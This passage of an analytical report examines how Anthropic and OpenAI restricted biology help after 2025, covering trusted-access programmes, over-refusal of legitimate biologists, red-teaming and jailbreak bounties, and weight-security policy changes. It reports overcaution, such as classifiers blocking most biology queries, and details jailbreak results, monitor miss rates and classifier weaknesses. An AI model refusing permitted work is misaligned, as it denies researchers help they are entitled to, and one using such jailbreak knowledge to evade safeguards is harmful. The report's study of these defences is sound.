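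The identity condition is the hardest to classify. OpenAI wrote that it "may require" more information from developers, and that those who hadn't provided it might be unable to use gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. This would be an access restriction if it applied to every developer, because some can't or won't identify themselves, but closer to ordinary enforcement if it applied only to suspicious accounts. It's unclear from the system card which OpenAI intended. The terms there don't cover gpt-5-thinking-nano, so an unidentified developer may still have been able to use the smallest model.

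Under the designation, most developers had new rules to follow but no clear new eligibility test to pass. They could build on GPT-5 from the day it launched, though with a greater risk of losing access later because of something their users did.

### Anthropic's exemptions

Anthropic could relax its safeguards for trusted customers when it launched Opus 4. Its policy required it to set criteria for sharing a less protected version of a model and to show that other controls would make up for the missing protection.

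Anthropic considered organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that each was legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed the usage policy. Approved customers received "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". Anthropic kept monitoring their use and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse or a customer went beyond the terms of the exemption.

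According to Anthropic's safeguards report, staff vetted these customers by hand and granted exemptions where "legitimate business needs" required them. The exemptions covered the classifiers, but Anthropic didn't mention changing the model's training, so Claude itself could presumably still refuse an exempted researcher's request.

The company had good reason to be selective about exemptions. It recognised that an attacker might pose as a trusted customer or steal a real customer's access key. It thought this unlikely because it vetted customers, set security requirements for them and monitored for leaked keys. But each additional exemption creates another key that could be stolen, and a small laboratory is less likely than a drug company to have staff who can protect it.

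It is not clear how open the exemption process was in practice. Anthropic wrote in the safeguards report that users whose legitimate work was blocked "can apply for exceptions", but in its companion report on activating ASL-3, it limited exemptions to organisations it already knew. A doctoral student with a personal subscription probably wouldn't have qualified. Anthropic didn't publish how many organisations it had exempted or how long the vetting took, so we can't tell whether the exemptions solved the problem for many biologists or only a few.

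### OpenAI's trusted access, from plan to product

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote that it was still building a trusted access programme for vetted customers in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences. These customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block help with weapons. Three weeks later OpenAI extended the plan to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and called it the Life Science Research Special Access Program.

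It is unclear when this programme opened. In July 2026, a year after the first announcement, OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* still began "We are building". But it also included instructions for requesting an application and described what the models could do "when we grant access". Most likely, OpenAI was already admitting some customers and hadn't updated the opening sentence. The programme was for "select institutions" that had service agreements with OpenAI, which had to apply through their account representative. This would have excluded a researcher who only had a monthly ChatGPT subscription.

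The first biology programme with a clear public opening date was for a different model.

| Date | Programme | Eligible users | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | Special access programme announced | Vetted customers in areas such as biodefence and life sciences | Detailed dual-use answers from ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's thinking models |
| 16 April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind research preview | Qualified enterprise customers in the US | A model specialised for biology |
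| May 2026 | Rosalind Biodefense | Trusted developers of biodefence tools, with early access for federal agencies | GPT-Rosalind, with access for developers sponsored by OpenAI |
| By September 2026 | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work |
| 11 September 2026 | GPT-Rosalind leaves preview | Eligible organisations worldwide | The latest Rosalind models, with published prices from 5 October |

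OpenAI announced the specialised model in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), nine months after the launch of ChatGPT agent. Applicants for access had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) described the release as a preview for "select enterprise customers". OpenAI warned on its application form, *Request access*, that it might be unable to admit every applicant at that stage.

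The customers OpenAI named were the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, all well-resourced organisations. Scientists elsewhere could use a free plugin that connected OpenAI's general models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI didn't present the plugin as a way around the biological safeguards.

GPT-Rosalind is also a new product, so its release date doesn't simply mark the end of the wait that began in July 2025. OpenAI had promised less restricted versions of its existing models, but it built GPT-Rosalind specifically for research. On LABBench2, a test of laboratory research, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks, most notably in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. OpenAI might well have restricted such a model even if it had never designated GPT-5.

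The biodefence programme came closer to one of the uses OpenAI had originally named. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered to sponsor access for trusted developers building defences against biological threats. Buntz reported the launch on 29 May in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026).

The tier that most resembles the 2025 plan is the one for OpenAI's general models. According to the application page, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant doesn't need an existing contract with the company. The approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. But the customer must accept demanding terms:

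- it must name someone to oversee access and watch for threats from insiders;
- it must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours;
- it must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this;
- it must accept that OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

A university may be able to meet these terms through its existing compliance office. A two-person start-up would find that much harder, and someone working alone has no organisation to apply on behalf of.

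OpenAI has gradually widened eligibility, but its announcements don't say how many organisations it has admitted under any of these programmes. This is the main gap in the evidence, because the same published rules could apply to a programme with twenty members or two thousand, and only the larger one would do much for biologists as a group.

### How much the 2025 safeguards cost biologists

Anthropic said its safeguards for Opus 4 would wrongly block only a small part of its traffic. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) called them "narrowly focused" and gave examples of customers using Claude for biology, including Benchling, where it helped researchers structure their data, and Biomni, where it sped up computational analysis of biological data. These examples suggest that much ordinary work in biology continued without interruption.

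A virologist, however, might have found Opus 4 close to unusable for practical questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Before launch, Anthropic ran its classifiers on this SecureBio test, on which OpenAI's models had outscored human experts. The classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer in 72.3% of cases. Anthropic reported this as evidence of good coverage, and noted that it didn't expect to block everything because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information.

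This is compatible with Anthropic's claim about its overall traffic, because so few customers ask about virology that a safeguard can affect most of virologists' conversations and still affect only a tiny share of the total. The test concentrates on difficult laboratory problems, though, so the rate across a virologist's whole working day would probably have been much lower.

Anthropic also retrained a classifier to test a method for repairing its weaknesses. Successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the retrained classifier was blocking more general biology, and that adding harmless examples to the training data could correct this. These figures come from an experiment and aren't error rates for Opus 4's customers. They suggest that making a classifier more resistant to attack can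 also make it block more of biologists' harmless questions, at least until the company corrects it further.

OpenAI was fairly open that its safeguards would probably hinder some legitimate users. In its GPT-5 system card, it wrote that its conservative policy was more likely to refuse harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through. Its help page later acknowledged that the standard safeguards could create "high friction for some researchers". The monitor's error rates also suggest excessive refusals, although they come from deliberately difficult examples.

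The move from o3 to GPT-5 may not have changed much for these researchers. On the risky but ordinary-looking prompts that OpenAI had also given ChatGPT agent, the version of o3 then deployed answered safely 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for gpt-5-thinking. If a legitimate researcher's questions resembled these prompts, o3 would already have withheld detailed, practical help about nine times in ten. Researchers therefore seem to have lost much of this help before the August designation, as part of the same preparations.

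GPT-5's safe-completions training may also have reduced the effect, because it made a useful overview more likely than a flat refusal. An overview would help someone learning about a method, but not someone whose experiment had failed because of one specific step.

### The broader blocks of 2026

The strongest complaints came a year after the 2025 launches, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is based on Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers after they learned that Fable 5 would send some biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions to an older Opus model.

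In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". It expected many false positives and knew they would frustrate legitimate users, but estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

This is unusually direct evidence of how a company weighs delay against a narrower product. Anthropic kept the earlier launch and put most of the burden on biologists. That may have been better for users as a whole, since programmers and lawyers would have gained nothing by waiting for a better biology classifier. But checking only whether a launch was on time can miss a large loss to one group.

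Anthropic released a corrected classifier on 7 August, after rewriting the rules behind it in more detail, consulting experts and retraining it. In the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and with more clinical tasks. The updated classifier still caught dual-use research, so most of the questions the original had diverted were probably ones that Anthropic considered harmless.

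Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company cited the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, as an example of how hard it is to separate research from harm in these fields.

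These restrictions shouldn't be counted as effects of the 2025 designations. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, whereas its assessments of Fable 5 indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious actor. With stronger evidence of danger, the company was willing to place a much larger burden on legitimate users.

Anthropic has also set up more formal programmes that supplement or replace its private exemptions. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, described the programme as invite-only in September 2026, citing an Anthropic document. Anthropic had also set up an access programme with the US government for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities, and said in September that it expected to open enrolment for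 scientists "soon".

### Who lost access?

After the 2025 designations, any biologist could still subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, or send GPT-5 a question through an app, but particular kinds of answer were restricted. Most biologists seem to have encountered occasional blocks, which count as added safeguards, while for those whose work involved growing or modifying viruses, the restriction was a scope change.

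Trusted access also restricts who can use the fuller version, through an eligibility test that favours large institutions. A drug company could ask Anthropic for an exemption in May 2025, and by the following spring it could apply for GPT-Rosalind if it operated in the US. Eligible institutions abroad had to wait until September 2026 for GPT-Rosalind, although they might have got into one of the other programmes earlier. Independent researchers still had no clear route into OpenAI's programmes.

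The restriction affected people with no intention of causing harm, because the withheld answers were useful to them too, and both companies thought some of those people should have them. One objection is that nobody lost anything they had been entitled to, since the companies considered these answers the most dangerous. That is a good argument for having the restriction, but it doesn't change the restriction's effect on legitimate users.

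Delay is hard to find in the launch dates but easier to see in biologists' access. OpenAI released the restricted version of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when the version for vetted biologists was still only a plan. Those biologists may have waited from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on when OpenAI quietly began to admit them. Anthropic's exempted customers may not have waited at all.

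## Red-teaming and jailbreak bounties before and after launch

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its maker's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI both had outsiders attack their biological safeguards before launch. Both also ran bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks, and continued them after launch.

A bad enough result before launch could have delayed a product, but no published result did. The companies fixed most of what the testers found and decided that some of it was allowed. OpenAI launched GPT-5 while it was still working on a fix for a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection.

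### How bad a result would have had to be

Under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a system can launch only if red-teaming shows that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help from it. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. It rejected a stricter reading that would require the safeguards to be completely effective against those threats, partly because the policy also requires monitoring and quick repairs, which implies that some attackers will get through.

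This interpretation makes the condition hard to fail. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". If that is tolerable, finding one universal jailbreak beforehand is not a reason to stop a launch. A tester would have had to show that such jailbreaks were easy to find or that Anthropic couldn't fix them quickly, and Anthropic didn't state a threshold for either.

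OpenAI's condition, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, also allows some risk to remain. In its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It thought that these would be hard to find, that it could ban people who tried to find them, and that its bounty and repair programmes would deal with any that became public.

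A bounty that opens after a product's launch can't delay that launch, though it may lead the company to fix or restrict the product later. But planning a bounty can affect the decision to launch, because a company that expects to catch jailbreaks after release doesn't need to be as certain that the product will resist them.

### Three rounds of attacks before Claude Opus 4

Outsiders attacked Anthropic's classifiers in three programmes before Opus 4 came out.

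| Programme | What people attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty, from August 2024 | A strict prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 183 active participants, roughly 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge | Earlier classifiers against chemical weapons | 339 people got past the first of eight questions | Four people answered all eight, after 50 hours on average |
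| Invited bounty, to 18 May 2025 | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not published | One universal jailbreak, which Anthropic patched |

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported the start of the earliest programme. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company hadn't yet released. The results are almost certainly those Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, since the top prize and the partner company, HackerOne, were the same. Participants sent in 113 reports and earned $95,000, mostly for partial successes. No report contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

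However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic in the Claude app, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. The test showed that classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of attack if they were strict enough, but it was much weaker evidence that classifiers customers would tolerate could do the same.

The public challenge showed that skilled people could beat a classifier system if they kept trying. Each of the four who answered every question needed at least an estimated 33 hours. After answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one. An automated grader also told them how their answers had scored, which is help a real attacker would lack.

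Anthropic launched a different system from both the prototype and the one used in the challenge. The challenge used questions about chemical weapons, while the launched classifiers were smaller and covered biology. A good result in the challenge couldn't establish that Opus 4 was ready, though a poor one might have led Anthropic to redesign its method.

The bounty that ended on 18 May was the closest to a final test. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explained that participants attacked unreleased classifiers developed to help the company meet ASL-3. The announcement offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled attacker who received the top payment for 50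 hours of work would earn $520 an hour.

According to a reposted copy of Perrigo's TIME article, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bounty had so far uncovered one universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched it and paid the finder $25,000.

The bounty closed four days before the launch, which left little time to fix a flaw found late. But in an experiment with older attack data, Anthropic needed only 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, although putting one into use could take days. A familiar kind of jailbreak might therefore not have delayed the launch, even if it had been reported on the bounty's final day. The main risk to the schedule was a fundamental weakness, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months to fix. There is no public sign that anyone found one.

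### What Anthropic tested on the release candidate

Anthropic also tested classifiers it was considering for release on a release candidate of the model. These classifiers blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming. This partly answers the worry that smaller classifiers would be weaker, but the attacks were old, and people trying to beat the new system would look for new ones.

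Anthropic ran a small trial to find out what an attacker would gain from a working jailbreak. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical training but no biology experience into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another also had an unrestricted model, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had recently discovered.

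The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak apparently damaged the model's answers so much that they were of little use to a novice. But with eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Technical problems disrupted the jailbreak group's work, so Anthropic gave the group an extra day.

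Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might do less damage to the model's answers. The damage varied widely when Cunningham and colleagues later tested two attacks on Opus 4. The model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

The trial helps to explain how Anthropic could launch while knowing that people had beaten its classifiers. Jailbreaks could be compatible with its standard if most took a long time to find, were quick to repair and made the model's answers worse. Anthropic reported that it had identified effective repairs for every weakness its testers had revealed, so it never publicly had to choose between delaying the launch and launching with a known, unrepaired jailbreak.

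### ChatGPT agent and the findings OpenAI resolved

OpenAI's 16 specialists made 179 submissions while attacking a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. They considered 110 unsafe and marked the other 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had seemed too cautious. Before release, OpenAI either patched or allowed each of the 16 submissions that exceeded its internal threshold.

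OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 16 it patched and how many it ruled acceptable. The split matters because patching could delay a launch, while ruling an answer acceptable takes almost no time. Such a ruling can be reasonable, since a scoring guide may give points for facts that are harmless on their own. But OpenAI wrote and interpreted the policy while wanting to release the product, and outsiders can't check its decisions.

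The UK AI Security Institute's seven universal attacks were the most serious findings, and OpenAI says it patched all of them. OpenAI had let the institute's testers read its content policy and the monitors' reasoning, so they had a large advantage over an ordinary attacker.

In its 40 hours of attacks, FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses that let it get past some of the defences, but never all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

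If red-teaming delayed any of the three launches, ChatGPT agent's is a likely candidate, because the UK institute's four rounds of attacks and fixes took time. But the early rounds used o3, so OpenAI could do some of this work before it finished the agent.

### GPT-5 and the jailbreak still open at launch

OpenAI organised a larger set of attacks on gpt-5-thinking.

| Testers | Effort | What they found | How OpenAI assessed it |
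|---|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists using the API | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content | The monitor would have blocked all 3 |
| Users of Gray Swan, a platform for attacking AI systems | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes (0.98%), of six kinds | The monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 examples, and the other two were grading errors |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses and one possible full bypass with much poorer answers | It would strengthen some parts after launch |
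| UK AI Security Institute | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer | It was working on a patch |

The biologists spent about eight hours per report, but about 127 hours per report with practically useful content. OpenAI's reassurance about both their campaign and Gray Swan's depends on the monitor, which OpenAI had reused from ChatGPT agent without new tests.

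OpenAI's review of the jailbreaks also tested the monitor on GPT-5's answers. The monitor would have caught all 61 genuine successes. At the miss rate of about 16% in OpenAI's earlier test, it would have missed about ten, so it seems to have done better against GPT-5's attackers than that test suggested. But many of the 61 were variations on a few methods, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a method that nobody had tried.

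OpenAI also had evidence that GPT-5 was safer than o3, which was already on sale. Testers who held or were pursuing doctorates compared conversations with the two models and judged GPT-5's safer in 60% of cases, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This weakened the case for postponing the launch, because customers would have gone on using o3 in the meantime.

OpenAI released GPT-5 knowing that one jailbreak passed every layer of safeguards, which is the best evidence that a bad test result could fail to stop a launch. The company relied on warnings and account bans to deal with anyone who developed the attack.

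Warnings and bans work better against the person who invents a jailbreak than against people who copy it, because the copiers don't need to repeat the failed attempts that set off the warnings. Anthropic considered the copying of jailbreaks that anyone can find online the most important threat to its own system. OpenAI didn't treat a complete bypass as a reason to wait, though the risk during those days or weeks may have been small because the jailbreak wasn't public, the institute had inside information about the safeguards, and a patch was on its way.

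### Why repaired faults prove so little

Suppose testers find seven faults in June, engineers repair them all by early July, and the product launches on 17 July as planned. Because the engineers finished in time, the public record would be the same whether the company had a firm rule against launching until every repair worked or had decided to launch on 17 July regardless and describe any remaining fault as an acceptable risk.

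The two companies would behave differently only if a serious fault were still open on 16 July, in which case the first would miss its date and the second wouldn't. On-time launches after successful repairs therefore can't show whether the tests could have stopped a launch. They also can't rule out a third possibility, that the repairs delayed the launch by a few days against an unpublished schedule.

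Of the three launches, GPT-5's gives the most evidence about whether red-teaming results could delay a release, and it suggests that their power to do so was limited. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would have launched whatever the testers found. Experts with inside access found one jailbreak, which is much less alarming than twenty that strangers could find in an afternoon. OpenAI might have waited for repairs if its testers had found those. The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent launches give even less evidence, since neither company reported a universal jailbreak that was still unrepaired on launch day.

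A company could fairly easily produce better evidence by stating before testing which result would postpone the launch, or by having the original testers confirm its fixes before release. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI left that confirmation until after launch.

### The bounties on released products

Anthropic moved its bounty participants onto Opus 4 on launch day, so their jailbreak attempts continued almost without a break. OpenAI's bounties mostly had fixed dates and covered one model at a time.

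| OpenAI bounty | Timing | Challenge | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Announced at launch in July 2025 | Ten questions, one jailbreak | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Ten questions, one jailbreak | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Five questions, one jailbreak | $25,000 |
| Ongoing private programme | Announced 9 July 2026 | Predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

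OpenAI invited researchers to attack models it had already deployed in its *Bio bug bounty* for ChatGPT agent and its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*. Both had a second prize of $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions using several jailbreaks. The bounties were a way to improve the safeguards, and their results couldn't have affected either launch.

The GPT-5 bounty also started late. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applications opened on 25 August and testing began on 16 September, 40 days after the launch. On launch day, OpenAI cited its bounty programme as one reason the remaining risk was acceptable, but the bounty it had already announced covered only ChatGPT agent. That bounty gave GPT-5 some indirect protection because the two products shared their monitors, but it wouldn't reward jailbreaks that worked only on GPT-5.

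The GPT-5.5 bounty was narrower. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reported that it covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026). The public may therefore never learn whether anyone won, although there are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret.

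Before that bounty ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would become an ongoing programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward for both models. The higher reward may mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, so researchers needed more encouragement, or it could equally mean that OpenAI had become more worried about them. We can't tell which without knowing the number of successful claims.

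By March 2026, Anthropic's continuing programme was paying up to $35,000. It mainly covered deployed systems, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says the company occasionally ran targeted tests of classifiers it hoped to launch later. The same programme can therefore also help decide whether the next product is ready. Participants couldn't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic had fixed it.

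### What later bounties found

Anthropic has published more about its bounty results than OpenAI has in its announcements. Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems after paid attackers had tried to beat them. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Safeguards | Model protected | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
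|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two-stage system with a linear probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' own estimates. The one universal jailbreak of the next system took 100 hours. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. The differences among the newer three are too small to mean much. For example, attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the newest system, and we would expect one or two at the two-stage system's rate.

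Cunningham and colleagues don't date these campaigns, so we can't tell which came before a launch. The oldest system protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the May 2025 bounty, so the results may include that bounty. If they do, Anthropic eventually counted four universal jailbreaks, while its spokesperson had mentioned one. The numbers might differ because some reports arrived late or were still awaiting review on launch day, or the two counts might be based on different definitions.

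A system with an empty result in the last column may still have been breakable. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system that protected Opus 4, so it would have passed if Anthropic had used that bounty alone as its launch test. Experts working outside the bounty did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

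## Weight security and policy revisions near the launches

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can run the model on other computers without the company's classifiers or account bans. Both companies therefore promised stronger security for the weights as well as stronger safeguards on the product. Anthropic's policy required the extra security as soon as the company couldn't rule out the danger, whether or not a launch was close.

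Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic both strengthened its security and eased the requirement for protecting the model's weights. It introduced more than 100 new security controls, and eight days before the launch it narrowed the range of attackers it had to stop from stealing the weights.

### What Anthropic built to protect the weights

In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic described a few of the new controls, including two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

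Limits on outbound data help protect model weights because the weights are so large. If a hypothetical model filled one terabyte and the secure system let out one megabyte per second, copying the model would take more than 11 days, during which the unusual traffic should set off an alarm. Anthropic's limits weren't yet that tight. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

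Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on company devices and required extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code. It used Claude to help review routine changes so that the new checks wouldn't slow its engineers much.

These controls had to stop some attackers and not others.

| In scope for ASL-3 | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
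| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| Corporate espionage teams | Sophisticated insiders |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |
| Basic insiders | |

Anthropic left out the states and the ten best-resourced groups because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. This is plausible for biology, since a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that teaches novices.

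Most of the security work had started long before the launch. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3, many of which it had already put in place. The list included second-person approval for access to the weights, approved software on every device and fake weights to lure intruders. It omitted the limits on outbound data, which may be why they were still "preliminary" seven months later.

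Some parts of the package only just met the standard. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2% at launch. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but the standard required only plans for auditing the finished system. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some ways around the controls still existed on launch day. Most large security programmes have such exceptions, and outsiders can't tell how serious these were.

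### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published much less about its weight security. Its June 2025 post on biology lists access controls, monitoring, hardened infrastructure and limits on outbound data. It also mentions internal teams that look for intruders and disloyal staff. The system card for ChatGPT agent covers the subject in one paragraph.

OpenAI wrote that it had applied the safeguards associated with High capability, but didn't say clearly whether these included the security controls its framework requires. It probably thought it had those controls in place, because the framework requires High security during development, before any release. But it didn't give a count of controls, a staffing figure or a list of attackers like Anthropic's.

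This makes the two companies hard to compare fairly. A company that hasn't said which attackers its security must stop can narrow the list without anyone noticing. Anthropic drew criticism over a footnote partly because the footnote was public. OpenAI's silence is no evidence that its requirement was stricter or stayed the same.

### How Anthropic narrowed its security requirement

Anthropic had revised the ASL-3 requirements several times before Opus 4, as the successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) show.

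| RSP version | Security required at ASL-3 | Preparation for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can't do so "without significant expense" | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Clarifies which attackers are in and out of scope | "ASL" now refers only to safeguards, no longer to models as well |
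| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Excludes targeted state attacks, and "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Adds a higher weapons threshold and drops the promise to define the next level's tests |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Also excludes all other sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Unchanged |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Keeps at least ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds | Safety roadmaps and risk reports |

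The largest reduction in the security requirement probably came well before the launch of Opus 4. In 2023, Anthropic wanted ASL-3 to make theft expensive even for a state. By March 2025, it had excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from the standard. Anthropic had described its October 2024 changes to the list of attackers as a clarification, but they weakened the protection required against states. That revision came seven months before Opus 4, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic made it to keep a particular launch date.

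The change of 14 May was much closer to the launch. Under version 2.1, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk". Under version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic" insider risk, from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider.

"Sophisticated insider" is a misleading label because it refers to a person's access rather than their skill. It applies to a junior engineer who can request an afternoon's use of one of those systems, but not to a brilliant hacker in the accounts department, who counts as a basic insider. The new standard therefore does not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights.

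The exclusion's importance depends on how many people it covers. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but gave no figure and didn't explain which systems "process" weights. If these include every system on which researchers run experiments with a model, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. It is also unclear whether an employee of a cloud company that hosts Claude would count as an insider, who might be excluded, or as a corporate spy, who would be in scope.

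One reader commented under *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements". The post's author agreed and thought this was a more significant retreat than the change to ASL-4 that the post was about.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and explained it in the policy's changelog. For biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. A small number of employees who could steal the model would therefore add little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but for those Anthropic worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

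The biological argument is reasonable but incomplete. Millions of people can try to jailbreak a public model, while only a few employees could steal one. But a theft could do more lasting harm, because nobody can recall stolen weights once they are posted online, whereas Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak within days. In its report on ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its biological threat model. Its case depends on such a theft being very unlikely, but it published no estimate of the likelihood.

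Some protection against these employees remained after the exclusion. Two-party control applies to anyone who needs access to the weights, including people the standard no longer covers. The standard still covers criminals who hack an employee's account, so Anthropic still has to protect the weights from outsiders using an insider's access. The change reduced what Anthropic had to prove, but it is less clear whether it reduced what Anthropic did to protect the weights.

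### Was the change needed for the launch?

Anthropic hasn't said why it made the change eight days before the release. The least favourable explanation is that it had already found it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, and its security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, it would have been breaking its own policy until 14 May unless it had interim security measures in place.

There are more innocent explanations. Anthropic might have exceeded the old standard temporarily but not wanted to bear the burden for long. It might have noticed while writing its safeguards reports that the old footnote committed it to more than it considered useful. Or it might have made its formal decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May, although it would then have had about a week to make the decision and share it with the board, which its policy required before it went ahead.

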